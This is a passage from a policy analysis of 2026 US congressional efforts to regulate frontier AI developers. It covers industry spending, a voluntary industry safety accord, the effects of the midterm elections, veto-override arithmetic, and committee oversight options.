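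Some AI industry money supports regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI safeguards. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the industry's warnings as running into "political intransigence in Washington." That is almost the reverse of the usual account, in which lobbyists kill a bill that politicians want.

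There is no good evidence that money decided what happened on the Senate floor in September. Paul has long opposed regulation of many kinds, and Cruz gave reasons he had been giving for more than a year. The spending more plausibly affected members who never had to take a public position, but that effect is very hard to measure.

### Do voluntary accords relieve the pressure?

On September 29, Speaker Johnson gave critics of the Accord their best evidence when he offered the industry's voluntary promise in place of a bill. He praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its "layers of internal and external review" but did not describe the law he would like.

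However, the order of events makes it hard to blame the Accord for the failure of that day's bill, and the Accord looks more like a justification for inaction than its cause. Cruz objected before the White House published the text, and he did not rely on it in the reasons that Roll Call reported. The Senate talks had already stalled, and the House had left Washington. Johnson and Trump had both opposed regulation two weeks earlier, before they had a signed promise to cite.

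It could still delay later bills. The first audits and board reviews are still to come, so an undecided senator can reasonably ask to see the results before taking a position. That could take a long time if the audits remain private.

Supporters of voluntary agreements expect them to supply the wording for a later law, and the Accord mentions this possibility. Tillis wanted companies to work out what rules they could operate under, perhaps with a certification, and then wanted Congress to write some of those rules into law. California did something like this when it turned the safety frameworks from the Seoul pledges into SB 53.

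In Congress, the Obernolte–Trahan draft required outside auditors in June 2026, almost four months before six companies promised to hire them. The main duties in Warner's bill, government access before release and mandatory incident reports, are not in the Accord. If Congress codified the Accord unchanged, Larkfield would have to hire an auditor but would still choose the standard the auditor applied.

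California's experience suggests that companies' voluntary commitments help legislators who already want a law but do much less to persuade a Speaker who doesn't want one. Three years after the first White House commitments, Congress had not made any of them a general legal requirement for frontier developers.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on November 3 and will take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, so the result gives them little mandate for a safety law. The industry still took it seriously. A month before the vote, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic Congress. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, though investors may have been thinking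 about taxes or data centers as much as safety rules.

By early December, the outgoing Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models. Its unfinished bills expire when it ends on January 3, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. The lame-duck session is the Republicans' last chance to write a law, including the part that overrides state rules, while they control both chambers. Democrats can expect a better deal if they wait a month, but they may act sooner if they fear a serious accident in the meantime.

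The new majorities will control the schedule, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor. Maria Cantwell, who wants independent testing and strong federal standards, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Lieu has privately suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI in the House. But one senator can still block a request for unanimous consent, and most bills will still need 60 votes. Democrats held only 47 seats before the election, counting the independents who sit with them, so they will need Republican support.

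They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. The handful of Republicans who sponsored safety bills in 2026 would not be nearly enough. In the last days of the lame duck, Trump could block a bill simply by not signing it, because an unsigned bill dies if Congress adjourns before the president's ten days to consider it (not counting Sundays) are up.

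In December 2020, Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. Members of Congress badly wanted the bill, and both chambers overrode the veto. Democrats could attach AI safety rules to a defense or spending bill in 2027, so that Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block them. Republicans who support the larger bill could still demand that Democrats remove the AI rules, as members of both parties did with preemption in 2025.

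Trump could sign an AI safety bill. He signed the Take It Down Act, and he wants a national standard that stops states from writing their own. He might accept some testing and reporting duties in exchange for that standard, but Trahan now proposes a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Democratic committee chairs in the House or Senate can hold hearings and subpoena documents without him, because neither requires a bill, 60 votes or a president's signature. In January they could ask the administration for its unpublished testing framework, or demand that Larkfield hand over the audit it promised to commission. A subpoena would legally require an answer, though the administration could resist in court for months and a company could object that the documents contain trade secrets. Members could then write the next bill using evidence that the companies and the White House have so far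 kept to themselves.
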